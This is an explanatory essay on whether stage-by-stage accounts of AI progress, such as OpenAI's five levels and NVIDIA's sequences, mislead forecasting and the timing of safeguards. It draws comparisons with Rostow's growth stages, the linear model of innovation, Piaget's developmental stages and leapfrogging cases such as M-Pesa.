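# Do stage-by-stage accounts of AI progress mislead forecasting and safety planning?

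## Stage models of AI and what people use them for

A stage model of artificial intelligence (AI) divides progress into named periods or levels that follow a fixed order. Some stage models describe the past seventy years of research, others rank systems that nobody has built yet, and most do a little of both. Companies use them to explain their plans, and investors and governments use them to judge what AI will do next and how long they have to prepare.

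A common stage model of AI has four stages: conversation, agency, embodiment and explosion. In the first, AI answers questions in ordinary language, as early versions of ChatGPT did. In the second, it becomes an agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, which runs code the agent writes. An agent asked about a trip can search for flights, compare prices and book one, instead of only describing how to find one. The third stage is embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, a vehicle or another machine. The fourth is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI better.

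The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor better than itself, which could then do the same.

This four-stage sequence combines models from companies and academic researchers. Those models differ in which stages they include and where each stage falls in the sequence.

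### Three published models

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, presented five levels to its staff at a meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg broke the story, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed the definitions:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
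5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

Quartz reported that a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an agent can act for its user for several days. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. According to *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*, which NDTV carried, the levels were meant to track progress towards software that outperforms people and to help outsiders follow the company's thinking about safety. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI regarded the scale as a work in progress that might change with feedback.

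Axios compared the scale to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The comparison breaks down because each level of driving automation includes the ones below it, and the AI levels may not. A car that can drive itself anywhere can also drive itself on a highway, but it is much less clear that an AI able to do the work of an organization must also be able to invent things. Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI avoid this problem by ranking how well a system performs, whatever kind of work it does.

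NVIDIA designs the chips used to train and run many of the largest AI models. People usually describe its sequence of AI progress in four steps: perception, generative, agentic and physical AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described it more loosely. In his speech at the CES trade show in January 2025, he named three steps, according to NVIDIA's write-up. He said AI began with perception (understanding images, words and sounds), moved on to generating text, images and sound, and was now entering the era of physical AI, which can reason, plan and act. He mentioned agentic AI later in the speech, as a set of tools for building software agents rather than as a separate step.

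Huang gave a different sequence in March 2026. In his keynote at NVIDIA's GTC conference, he said AI had progressed from perceiving to generating, then to reasoning, and then to doing productive work (transcript, NVIDIA, 2026). He tied the later steps to products: ChatGPT for generation, OpenAI's o1 model for reasoning, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for agents. Compared with his version fourteen months earlier, the sequence in this passage adds agents and leaves out robots.

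*AI generations* (Wu, You and Du, 2025), an academic example from the University of Florida, sorts the field's history and possible future into four generations. AI 1.0, or information AI, covers the 1950s to the 2010s and finds patterns in fixed data, as in spam filters and product recommendations. AI 2.0, agentic AI, runs from the 2010s to the present and makes its own decisions in digital environments. AI 3.0, physical AI, starts in 2024 and covers machines that perceive, plan and act under real-world uncertainty. AI 4.0, conscious AI, is speculative. Its systems would set their own goals and train themselves without human intervention, and might have some form of awareness.

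Unlike OpenAI and NVIDIA, the three researchers propose a reason why one generation follows another. They argue that the main bottleneck shifted from algorithms to computing power around 2012 and then to specialized data, and that each shift prompted a new generation. But they describe the generations as overlapping layers rather than "a strict chronology", since symbolic reasoning, statistical learning and robotics advanced in parallel.

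Their own worked example bears out the caution. Wu, You and Du compared three ways of steering a robot dog across an indoor course ten meters square, with obstacles in random places:

- Routes computed in advance, on the model of the early robot Shakey, failed as soon as the map changed.
- A controller that had learned by trial and error succeeded 95% of the time on slightly altered layouts, with paths about 1.20 times the ideal length.
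- A robot that mapped its surroundings as it walked succeeded 90% of the time in unstructured real settings, with paths about 1.35 times the ideal.

The most advanced system scored lower than its predecessor, probably because it faced a harder setting, so the scores reflect a change of task more than a gain in performance. The oldest of the three approaches comes from a robot that predates the official start of physical AI by half a century.

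### Where the models disagree

| Model | Agents | Robots | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage sequence | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
| OpenAI's levels, July 2024 | Level 3 | No level | No level of its own; level 4 is help with invention |
| Huang, January 2025 | No step of their own | Step 3, the latest | No step |
| Huang, March 2026 | Step 4, the latest | No step | No step |
| AI 1.0 to 4.0, 2025 | AI 2.0, from the 2010s | AI 3.0, from 2024 | AI 4.0, speculative |

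Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. The Florida researchers count AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go in 2016, as agentic AI, along with automated trading systems. By that definition, agents are older than ChatGPT. OpenAI puts agents two levels above chatbots because it means something narrower, a general assistant that can work unsupervised for days. Both definitions are reasonable, but a claim that "agents come second" can't be checked until its author picks one.

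Conversation is just as hard to place. It is the first stage in both the four-stage sequence and OpenAI's scale, but Wu, You and Du describe large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a precursor of AI 4.0, which would put fluent conversation near the end of their sequence.

Only the Florida model gives self-improvement a stage, and that stage differs from Good's feedback loop. The researchers mention that AI 4.0 systems might bootstrap their own improvement, but the four tests they propose for such systems measure other abilities: inventing sub-goals, judging one's own confidence correctly, adapting to a new task from few examples, and coping with disturbances. An AI could pass all four without speeding up AI research, or fail the sub-goal test and still greatly help the people who do that research.

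### Manheim's objections, and what became of the levels

David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, criticized OpenAI's levels soon after the press reported them. He argued first that several of the levels describe superintelligence, not steps towards human-level AI as Bloomberg had presented them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many fields. In Manheim's view, a level 2 system would already think far faster than any person and remember more. A level 4 system might think better, and a level 5 system would resemble what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller minds working as one. Manheim allowed that OpenAI might intend systems only as capable as people and human organizations. Even then, he thought the five descriptions were separate applications or outcomes, and that it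 was confused to call them levels.

Manheim's second objection was to the order of the levels. OpenAI could number them only if it knew what each one requires and that AI would meet those requirements in sequence, and he doubted that it knew either. Many people work competently on their own without being able to solve problems at doctoral level, and organizations with no PhDs run grocery stores, taxi companies and factories. If the same holds for AI, a future model might do the work of an organization without being able to innovate, or innovate without being able to work alone for several days. He concluded that the levels were more likely a marketing device, meant to suggest that OpenAI's systems would develop predictably.

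The human examples show only that people can have one of these abilities without another, and people already have common sense and decades of practice at recovering from mistakes. A language model needs another source of that resilience. Step-by-step reasoning is a plausible one, so reasoners may well have had to come before useful agents. The products did arrive in that order, o1 first and capable coding agents after it, and Huang's 2026 account gives the same order. But this is weak evidence that reasoning was a prerequisite for agency, because we would see the same order if reasoning had merely come earlier. Manheim's point is stronger for the top of the scale, because nobody at OpenAI has publicly explained why invention should precede running an organization.

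OpenAI used the levels for a while. In the autumn of 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described o1 as an early, "GPT-2 stage" reasoner, and Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* placed the model at the start of level 2, with agents next. That November he said that levels worked better than asking whether a system was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He gave a similar reason in a January 2025 Bloomberg interview, summarized in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, saying that some people would call each of the five levels AGI and that the levels were supposed to show more specifically where things stood. By August 2025 he was describing progress to CNBC, in a story that Newsio (2025) reposted, as a "continuing exponential" of capability, which is a smooth curve without levels.

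OpenAI's main statements of 2026 use other milestones. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets out the company's plan without mentioning the five levels. It announces a "third phase" of OpenAI, but its phases are periods in the company's development: research, then products, then making advanced AI abundant and affordable. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That phrase describes an era and doesn't place the model on the 2024 scale.

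OpenAI now names its dated milestones after research jobs. In October 2025, Altman said the company might have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026). The company announced the intern on schedule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that people can hand a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced scientist several days. On OpenAI's 2024 scale, such a system fits both level 3, since it does days' worth of work, and level 4, since it aids invention. Altman and Pachocki expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. The 2024 scale had no separate level for this kind of research, which became the first goal on the company's list two years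 later.

### Who publishes stage models

The people who publish stage models often gain from them. Huang's 2026 sequence was also an argument about demand for chips, because each step needs more computation than the one before. He estimated that in two years the computation AI work requires had risen about 10,000-fold and usage about 100-fold, a combined increase of about a million-fold. Minutes later he told the audience he saw at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027.

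OpenAI planned to show its levels to investors. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) pointed out another advantage of the scale, which is that it omits the term AGI and so left OpenAI's board free to choose when to declare it. Under the company's structure at the time, the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover technology past that point. Goldman added that OpenAI might "leapfrog a level or two" and announce AGI suddenly. The Florida researchers work in a laboratory that studies robots and construction, and had support from the US Air Force's research office and an NVIDIA technology center. They declared no conflict of interest.

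NVIDIA's and OpenAI's commercial interests explain what their stage models emphasize. NVIDIA sells chips, so it has reason to stress the stages that use the most computation. OpenAI sold chatbots and no robots in 2024, so it had little reason to give robots a level. These interests don't make either sequence of stages false, and both companies may know things about the next few years that a disinterested observer doesn't, because NVIDIA sees its customers' orders and OpenAI sees its unreleased models.

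### Three uses, and what an error costs in each

People use stage models for three purposes, which require very different things of them. One is to describe the past. A model used this way only needs to put events in roughly the right order and give them labels that help readers remember them. The Florida researchers date the start of agentic AI to the 2010s, while Huang dates it to Claude Code. At least one of these labels is misleading, but this matters little because the events are on record and anyone can sort them again.

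The second use of stage models is forecasting. The forecaster identifies the stage AI has reached and expects the next one on the list. Altman's calendar for 2025 to 2027 has this form, with a new kind of ability for each year. For this use, the order has to hold for future events, and a mistake wastes money and attention. An investor who took Huang's three steps of January 2025 literally would have expected robots next and might have overlooked coding agents, which Huang later described as the turning point for demand. That investor could at least change course as evidence came in, though only after placing some bets on the wrong stage.

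Third, people use stage models to schedule safeguards, deciding that work on some protection can wait until a given stage arrives. Suppose a government accepts the four-stage sequence and plans to write rules for automated AI research once robots are common in homes and workplaces. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028 and the robots are late, the rules will not exist when the government needs them. The sequence would also have misled officials into treating clumsy robots as evidence that the fourth stage was far away.

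Errors in this third use are also lopsided. A safeguard that is ready too early wastes money and may slow down useful products, but one that is ready too late leaves people exposed to harm, some of which, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, cannot be undone. This is a reason to tie safeguards to measured abilities instead of to an "agentic" or "physical" era, as Anthropic does with its AI Safety Levels. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* says the model required stronger safeguards because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

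People mix the three uses, often within one document. Wu, You and Du say their stages are not a strict chronology, which is a fair defense of their model as history. But they also recommend the model as a guide to "crafting responsible governance", and their timeline puts physical AI before conscious AI. A policymaker who follows that recommendation needs to know whether conscious AI has to come after physical AI, and the disclaimer doesn't settle that.

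## What a stage theory claims, and how earlier stage theories fared

A stage model becomes a theory when someone uses it to say what must come next. Whoever does so makes four claims, and people seldom keep them apart:

1. Fixed order: the stages always begin in the same sequence. A single case in which a later stage began before an earlier one refutes this.
2. Prerequisites: each stage makes the next one possible. A case of the later stage without the earlier one refutes this, even if something else did the earlier stage's job.
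3. Clear boundaries: one stage gives way to the next at a point that observers can identify. Measurements that climb gradually through the supposed boundary count against this, and so do stages that run side by side for long periods.
4. One path: everyone who reaches the end gets there through the same stages. Two cases that arrived by different routes refute it.

The prerequisite claim is the strongest. If it is true, the order is fixed and there is only one path, because nobody can reach a stage without first passing through the one before. But a fixed order and a single path don't imply that each stage is a prerequisite for the next. A school may teach every pupil about the Romans before the Tudors, every year, though no pupil needs to know about the Romans to understand the Tudors. The prerequisite claim also doesn't imply sharp boundaries, since one stage can be a prerequisite for another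 and still change gradually into it.

### Classifications and partial orders

A classification sorts cases into kinds without making any of these claims. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, for example, sorts systems by how well they perform. Events can make a classification less useful but can't refute it.

A partial order lies between a classification and a stage theory. In a partial order, some items must precede others, and the remaining pairs can come in either order. Builders must lay the foundation before the walls go up and put up the walls before the roof, but they can plant the garden at any point. Two rules define the relation "must precede": no item is required to precede itself, and if the foundation must precede the walls and the walls must precede the roof, then the foundation must precede the roof.

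A dependency graph shows such a relation, with an arrow from each item to the items that depend on it. Four items can be arranged in 24 orders, and a four-stage theory allows only one. The rules for the house allow four, because the garden can come first, second, third or last.

The difference matters for forecasting because, under a partial order, slow progress on one item may be no evidence about the next. When a house is being built, for example, an unplanted garden is little evidence of when the roof will be finished.

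### Rostow's stages of economic growth

The American economic historian Walt Rostow made all four claims about whole countries. *The Five Stages of Growth* (Rostow, 1960) placed every society in one of five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and the age of high mass-consumption. During the preconditions stage, a country acquires banks, transport and an effective central state. During take-off, which lasts a decade or two, growth becomes its normal condition. The country reaches maturity about sixty years after take-off begins, and most families then acquire cars and household appliances. Rostow wrote that the stages were "not merely descriptive" and had "an inner logic and continuity".

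He marked take-off by a rise in investment from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. The rise mattered because economists of the time calculated an economy's growth rate by dividing the share of income it invests by the capital it needs for each extra unit of yearly output. If each extra unit needs 3.5 units of capital, an economy that invests 5% of its income grows by 1.4% a year, and one that invests 10% grows by 2.9%. With population growth of 1% a year, income per person takes more than 150 years to double in the first economy and under 40 in the second.

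Simon Kuznets, who had helped create modern national income statistics, argued in *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963) that any theory of stages should give each stage testable features of its own and explain how it grows out of the one before. He then compared Rostow's dates with figures from countries that had long statistical series, and did not find the predicted doubling of the investment share. Where the share rose, it rose over many decades, and output did not speed up in the take-off years as Rostow's formula implied. Later estimates for Britain by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts show the same slow rise, from about 6% of output in 1760 to 8% in 1801 and 12% in 1831. The doubling took some seventy years, while Rostow had put Britain's take-off in the two decades after 1783.

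Rostow could answer that national totals hide what mattered most to him, a few fast-growing industries that pulled others along. This idea is more defensible, and several of his critics thought it the most valuable part of the book. But it has no numerical mark, so it is hard to say when a take-off begins. Rostow dated Turkey's to 1937 and added in a footnote that its success was still uncertain nearly a quarter of a century later. J. H. Habakkuk, who reviewed the book in 1961, concluded that people could identify a take-off only in retrospect. Rostow also wrote that India and China had launched theirs during the 1950s. A catastrophic famine began in China at the end of that decade, and India's growth did not pick up until about 1980.

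Habakkuk also found problems with the order of the stages. Preconditions should come before take-off, but the main changes in English farming and transport happened during the period of faster growth, and the relevant Russian farm reforms came after take-off had begun. These changes were part of the acceleration that Rostow wanted to explain.

The most damaging argument against the prerequisites came from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) accepted as broadly true Karl Marx's remark that an industrial country shows a less developed one its future, since Germany had in some sense followed England's path. But latecomers industrialized without much of what England had started with. Early British factory owners relied largely on private wealth and reinvested profits. German firms got long-term loans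 from large banks, which also took seats on their boards. In Russia, where the banks were too weak for this, the state raised the money through taxes and spent it on railways and heavy industry.

Fishlow (2003), in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*, identifies the central idea as substitution for "supposed prerequisites", of which capital was only one. St John (2024), in *Economic Backwardness*, adds that a wage-earning labor force and entrepreneurial initiative were also missing, and that large, capital-intensive plants were among the substitutes. Historians still argue about how much the banks and the state achieved, since a bank that lends to a growing industry may be following demand rather than creating it. This dispute doesn't affect the case against Rostow, because Germany and Russia built modern industry without Britain's starting conditions, which shows that those conditions were not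 prerequisites.

Every industrializing country needed capital, but the latecomers Gerschenkron studied did not raise it the way Britain had. A theory can therefore be wrong that a particular institution is a prerequisite, even if the function that institution served is necessary.

Of Rostow's four claims, the claim that stages have clear boundaries fit the data worst. Gerschenkron's cases refuted two others, that all countries follow a single path and that stages have prerequisites. The fourth, that stages come in a set order, holds only roughly. Apart from a few oil exporters, countries have generally built up industry before most of their households could afford cars, but the finer sequence of preconditions followed by take-off doesn't hold.

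### The linear model of innovation

The linear model of innovation is another stage theory. It holds that basic research leads to applied research and development, then to production, and finally to marketing. Stephen Kline, an engineer, and Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, criticized this model in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). They argued that innovation usually begins with a design, and that designers mostly use what they and their colleagues already know.

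Their best example was the bicycle. When they wrote, nobody had produced an acceptable mathematical analysis of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright, although people had been building and improving bicycles for a century. If innovation had to start with science, they observed, there would be no bicycles. Technology also influences science. Thomas Edison needed an analysis of the parallel circuit for his lighting system, so he had to pay a mathematician to work one out, and it became basic to electrical engineering.

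Their alternative, the chain-linked model, has a central chain that runs from design through testing and production to marketing. Feedback loops lead from each step back to earlier ones, and from customers to the next design. Stored knowledge and research lie alongside the whole chain instead of at its start. An engineer who wants a carburetor that mixes fuel and air more finely first checks whether a known device will do the job, then asks colleagues, searches the literature and consults specialists. The engineer needs new research only if all of these fail. Research can also prompt an invention directly, as it did with lasers, and industry in turn supplies science with instruments.

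This removes the fixed order and the single path, and the boundaries between stages don't hold up either. According to Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020), the team at Bell Labs that invented the transistor returned to semiconductor theory several times to explain its experimental results, and each revision of the theory made the next device possible. The same people were doing basic research and product development on one project.

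The prerequisite claim holds up better. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and nobody explained how it works until 1971, so a drug can come before the theory that explains it. But the electric generator does depend on Michael Faraday's discovery in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current. Vaccines fall somewhere between these cases. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, before anyone understood infection, but no one repeated the success with another disease for almost ninety years, until after the germ theory. Because only some inventions need a particular piece of science, the relation between science and invention is a partial order.

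The historian David Edgerton objects that critics of the linear model were attacking a position hardly anyone held. He titled an essay "'The linear model' did not exist", and later wrote in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* (2007) that "no academic would be seen dead advocating" it. His objection has some merit. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) also argues that many of the criticisms rest on loose interpretations.

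Officials were less careful than academics. The US National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, stated in its second annual report that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in Works in Progress). In January 1952, President Harry Truman sent Congress the foundation's first report with a message that described all technological development as dependent on basic research (Truman Library). These statements show a government agency using the prerequisite claim to justify its budget, but they don't show that anyone held the strictest version, in which every invention starts in a laboratory.

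Edgerton himself thinks the model is embedded in the standard histories of technology, even though scholars disown it. It may be embedded in policy too. *The End of the Line*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews a book whose authors argue that government funders still see the path from science to technology as one-way.

### Piaget's stages of childhood

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed the best-known stage theory. In his account, infants up to about two learn through their senses and movements. Children from two to seven use words and images but reason poorly about quantity. From seven to eleven they reason logically about concrete things, and from about eleven they can reason about abstractions and hypotheses. Piaget allowed the ages to vary but not the order, because he thought each stage reorganizes the abilities of the one before.

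In one of Piaget's tests, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters, spreads one row out while the child watches, and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Younger children tend to say that the longer row has more, while older ones know that moving the counters doesn't change the number. But a child who passes this test at six or seven may not grasp until about nine that reshaping a ball of clay leaves its weight the same. Piaget knew of such gaps and called them *décalage*. They complicate his stage boundaries, because the same child is in one stage for number and another for weight.

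Robert Siegler, an American psychologist, proposed that development looks like a series of overlapping waves. At any age, children have several competing ways of solving a problem. As they grow up, they change how often they use each one and occasionally add a new one. In an experiment published in 1987, Siegler gave addition problems to children in kindergarten, first grade and second grade, timed their answers, and asked after each problem how they had solved it. The table gives the percentage of problems on which children used each method.

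| Method | Kindergarten | First grade | Second grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed or gave no method | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Counted everything from one | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Counted on from the larger number | 30 | 38 | 40 |
| Split the problem into easier ones | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Remembered the answer | 16 | 44 | 45 |

Every grade used more than one method, and most children used at least three. The timings also showed how pooled data can suggest a stage that no child is in. Earlier researchers had found that average solution times rose with the smaller of the two numbers, as they would if children always counted on from the larger one, and had concluded that young schoolchildren add this way. Siegler's pooled timings showed the same pattern, but the children reported counting on for only 36% of the problems.

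Children can misreport their own thinking, but here the timings supported their reports by fitting the counting-on pattern best on the problems where children said they had counted on. A more serious objection is that methods of addition are not Piaget's stages. However, Siegler later found that five-year-olds also mixed several kinds of reasoning on the task with the rows of counters.

Piaget's order holds up better than Rostow's. Children generally understand number before weight, and in Siegler's table they come to count from one less and answer from memory more. Some of the prerequisites also look real, since a child can't count on from five without knowing what comes after it. But the stages don't have clear boundaries, and it's doubtful that everyone follows a single path. A 1969 study of Mexican villages found that potters' children understood earlier than their neighbors that reshaping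 clay doesn't change its amount. Many adults, especially those with little schooling, do badly on Piaget's tests of abstract reasoning, and Piaget conceded in 1972 that adults might reach his last stage only in the kind of work they know.

### The dependency graph for AI

The four-stage sequence runs from conversation to agency, then to embodiment, then to explosion. For each of these three transitions we can ask, as Gerschenkron did about British capital, whether the later stage could happen without the earlier one and, if not, what exactly it needs.

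Chatbots helped AI agents arrive sooner, but they weren't a prerequisite. They can look like one because agents that use a browser or write code came to public notice after chatbots did. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web, following links and collecting quotations. WebGPT needed a language model, but not an earlier successful chatbot. Chatbots helped later agents because companies taught models to follow instructions partly to make better assistants, and because income from chatbots paid for further research.

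The claim that agency must come before embodiment is partly true by definition, because a robot that carries out a series of steps towards a goal is an agent in the broad sense. But the sequence places software agents before robots, and robots don't depend on them. Shakey found its way around rooms in the late 1960s, and robot vacuum cleaners were on sale long before any program could book a flight. A robot that follows spoken requests in an unfamiliar kitchen probably needs something like a language model, but it can use one directly, as some of Google's research robots did in 2022, without waiting for software agents to succeed.

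The claimed link from embodiment to explosion has the least support, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. Physical machines may still matter, though, because the research depends on a supply of chips and power.

The claim that agency leads directly to an intelligence explosion is much better supported, but the four-stage sequence obscures this link by placing robots between the two. Research is a long series of actions in which someone writes a program, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next. If an AI can only answer questions, a person has to do all of that, and the research goes no faster than the person works. AI can help improve AI without being a general agent. Google, for instance, has used specialized machine learning to lay out parts of the chips on which it trains AI. But I. J. Good's machine, which designs its own successor, has to carry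 out long projects by itself.

With the doubtful arrows gone, the graph looks like this:

```
language models -----> conversation
language models -----> software agents -----> intelligence explosion
robot bodies and control -----> embodied AI
```

The only remaining rule about the order of the four stages is that agency precedes explosion, which 12 of the 24 possible orders satisfy. Adding the rule that conversation precedes agency leaves four orders, because robots can come first, last or anywhere between. The four-stage sequence is one of these, so it may still turn out to be correct, but counting the orders doesn't tell us how likely each one is.

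These arrows hold for the way companies build AI now. An agent trained entirely by trial and error in simulated worlds might not need a language model, much as Russia industrialized without strong banks. The arrow into the intelligence explosion is more likely to hold for other methods, because it requires only that a certain job be done, whatever kind of system does it.

### Whether anyone takes the stages literally

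Defenders of AI stage models can reply as Edgerton did for the linear model. They can say that the four stages are a simplification for speeches and slides, and that critics who refute a strict sequence are refuting something no serious person believes. This reply fairly describes many speakers. Jensen Huang's steps changed between January 2025 and March 2026 without weakening his argument for more chips, so their order can't have mattered much to it.

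Rostow's case shows why a disclaimer isn't enough. In his book, he called the stages "an arbitrary and limited way of looking at the sequence of modern history", but he still gave them dates and an inner logic. He then advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, according to the HET Website. In a March 1961 request for foreign aid, Kennedy asked Congress to make the 1960s the decade in which many poorer nations would move into self-sustained growth. The request used the language of Rostow's take-off stage but omitted his caveat.

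How people use a stage model is better evidence of how literally they take it than how they describe it. One test is to swap two of the stages and see whether the plan changes. A government that meant to regulate automated research only once robots were common would have to change its plan if automated research came first, even if every official involved called the stages a rough guide.

Kline and Rosenberg had a kinder explanation for why discredited models last. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, they wrote that people don't give up a model of something complicated until they have a better one. For AI, the replacement can be as simple as the graph above, which takes three lines and doesn't require planners to wait for robots.

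## Leapfrogging: reaching a later stage without the earlier one

Leapfrogging, or reaching a later stage without passing through an earlier one, can happen in two ways. A society or firm can skip a stage that others went through, as most Kenyans did when they got mobile phones without ever having had a landline. A technology can also skip a stage that people expected it to go through. Driverless taxis, for example, opened to the public before anyone had sold a working car that drives itself but asks a person to take over when it gets into difficulty.

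Kenyan officials could study landlines and the rules for them in other countries, but when a whole technology skips a stage, nobody has an example to study. The stage and the safeguards people had meant to build during it exist only in forecasts.

### Why leaders fall behind

Economists often use "leapfrogging" more narrowly, to mean a latecomer overtaking the leader. In 1993 Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon proposed a mechanism by which a country's lead causes it to be overtaken. Workers in the leading country have long practice with the old technology, so they produce a lot and earn high wages. Then a new technology appears that could eventually do better, but nobody has practiced it yet. Switching would at first lower output for producers in the leading country, while producers in a poorer country, who were never very good at the old technology, see a way into the market.

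Some invented figures show how this works:

| | Daily wage | Units per worker, old method | Cost per unit, old method | Units per worker, new method at first | Cost per unit, new method at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $100 | 10 | $10.00 | 6 | $16.67 |
| Follower | $50 | 4 | $12.50 | 6 | $8.33 |

No firm in the leading country switches, because the new method would raise its costs by two-thirds. Firms in the follower country do switch, and they can now undercut the leader. Suppose practice then raises their output to 15 units a day. Even if their wages double to $100, each unit costs them only $6.67. A firm in the leading country that switches at this point starts at 6 units a day, against rivals with years of experience. Yet every firm chose the cheapest method open to it at the time.

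Leapfrogging requires a large wage gap and a new technology that starts out worse for experienced producers but ends up much better. Experience with the old technology must also be of little use with the new one, since otherwise the leader can switch as easily as anyone. Small improvements to an existing technology widen the lead instead, because they favor experienced producers.

Something similar happens between firms, because a better product partly replaces a monopolist's existing sales, while a newcomer has none to lose.

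### Mobile money in Kenya

Kenya skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, though it didn't overtake other countries by doing so. In 2007 it had about thirty mobile subscriptions and fewer than one fixed line per hundred people. Mobile networks were much cheaper to extend to scattered villages because a single mast can serve everyone for miles around, while a landline company has to run a wire to each home.

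The more surprising leap was in banking. A national survey in 2006 found that only about 27% of Kenyan adults used any formal financial service. In March 2007 Safaricom, the country's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa, which moves money by text message. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer can then send the money to another phone, whose owner collects cash from an agent, and neither person needs a bank account.

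The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri surveyed Kenyan households and found that the share with an M-Pesa user rose from 43% in 2008 to 70% in 2009 and 96% by 2014. By 2019, more than 80% of Kenyan adults used some formal financial service, a category that includes mobile money.

Kenya had no law for mobile money. The Banking Act covered firms that take deposits and lend them out, and Safaricom didn't intend to lend. In February 2007, the central bank sent the company a letter of no objection, with conditions, rather than making it wait for legislation. Safaricom had to keep customers' money in a trust account at a commercial bank, apart from its own funds, and could not lend it or keep the interest. It also had to cap the size of transactions and report regularly to the central bank.

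Commercial banks complained about their new competitor, and in late 2008 the acting finance minister ordered an audit. In January 2009 the authorities announced that the service was sound. Parliament passed a National Payment System Act in 2011, and the detailed regulations came in August 2014, more than seven years after the launch.

For most of that time, the central bank supervised Safaricom on the basis of a letter. This was lighter than the supervision of banks, but it covered the main danger, that Safaricom might lose or spend its customers' money. It also depended on the central bank dealing with one large company that wanted its approval and had a valuable telephone business to protect, and another regulator might not be in that position.

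### What a leap still needs

M-Pesa skipped bank branches, but a commercial bank still held its customers' money, and agents checked customers' identity against national identity cards that most adults already carried. Like the German and Russian firms that Gerschenkron described, Safaricom found a substitute for one institution but still needed others.

The same service, M-Pesa, failed in South Africa, where most adults already had bank accounts. Vodacom launched it there in 2010, hoping for 10 million users, and closed it in 2016 with about 76,000 active ones. The failure fits the account by Brezis and her colleagues, in which people well served by an old technology have little reason to try a new one.

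Rural electricity in Kenya shows another limit to leapfrogging. Many rural Kenyans bought small solar panels instead of waiting for a connection to the grid. In a 2016 paper, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram compared homes that had solar panels with homes on the grid. The panels ran lights, phone chargers and some televisions, but their owners also wanted irons and refrigerators, which need far more power. These families had leapfrogged the grid for lighting but were still waiting for it to run most other appliances.

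People may also lack the skills needed to skip a stage. The One Laptop per Child program gave cheap computers to children in poor countries, hoping they could learn without first having better schools. Julian Cristia and colleagues tested it in about 320 rural primary schools in Peru, randomly choosing which ones received laptops. Those schools went from 0.12 to 1.18 computers per pupil. After about fifteen months, their scores in mathematics and language were no better than those of the other schools. The program had given teachers little help in using the laptops in lessons.

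When someone proposes skipping a stage, it is worth asking what that stage did and who or what will do it instead. Kenya's central bank had a plan for keeping deposits safe, but the laptop program had no good plan for teaching.

### The six levels of driving automation

Cars offer a case in which a technology skipped a stage that its own engineers had numbered. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard list of levels, first issued in 2014 by an association of vehicle engineers. It sorts features by which parts of the driving the car does and which parts a person does:

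| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional automation | Car | Car | Person on standby | Limited conditions |
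| 4: High automation | Car | Car | Car | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever an ordinary driver could go |

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road even while the car steers. At Level 3 the driver can look away but must be ready to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car has to bring itself to safety, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights, so nobody inside needs to be able to drive.

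Each level includes the driving functions of the levels below it, but not necessarily all the places where they work. A Level 4 shuttle confined to a city center can't drive on the highway that a Level 2 car handles every day. The levels also apply to features rather than whole vehicles, so the same car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking.

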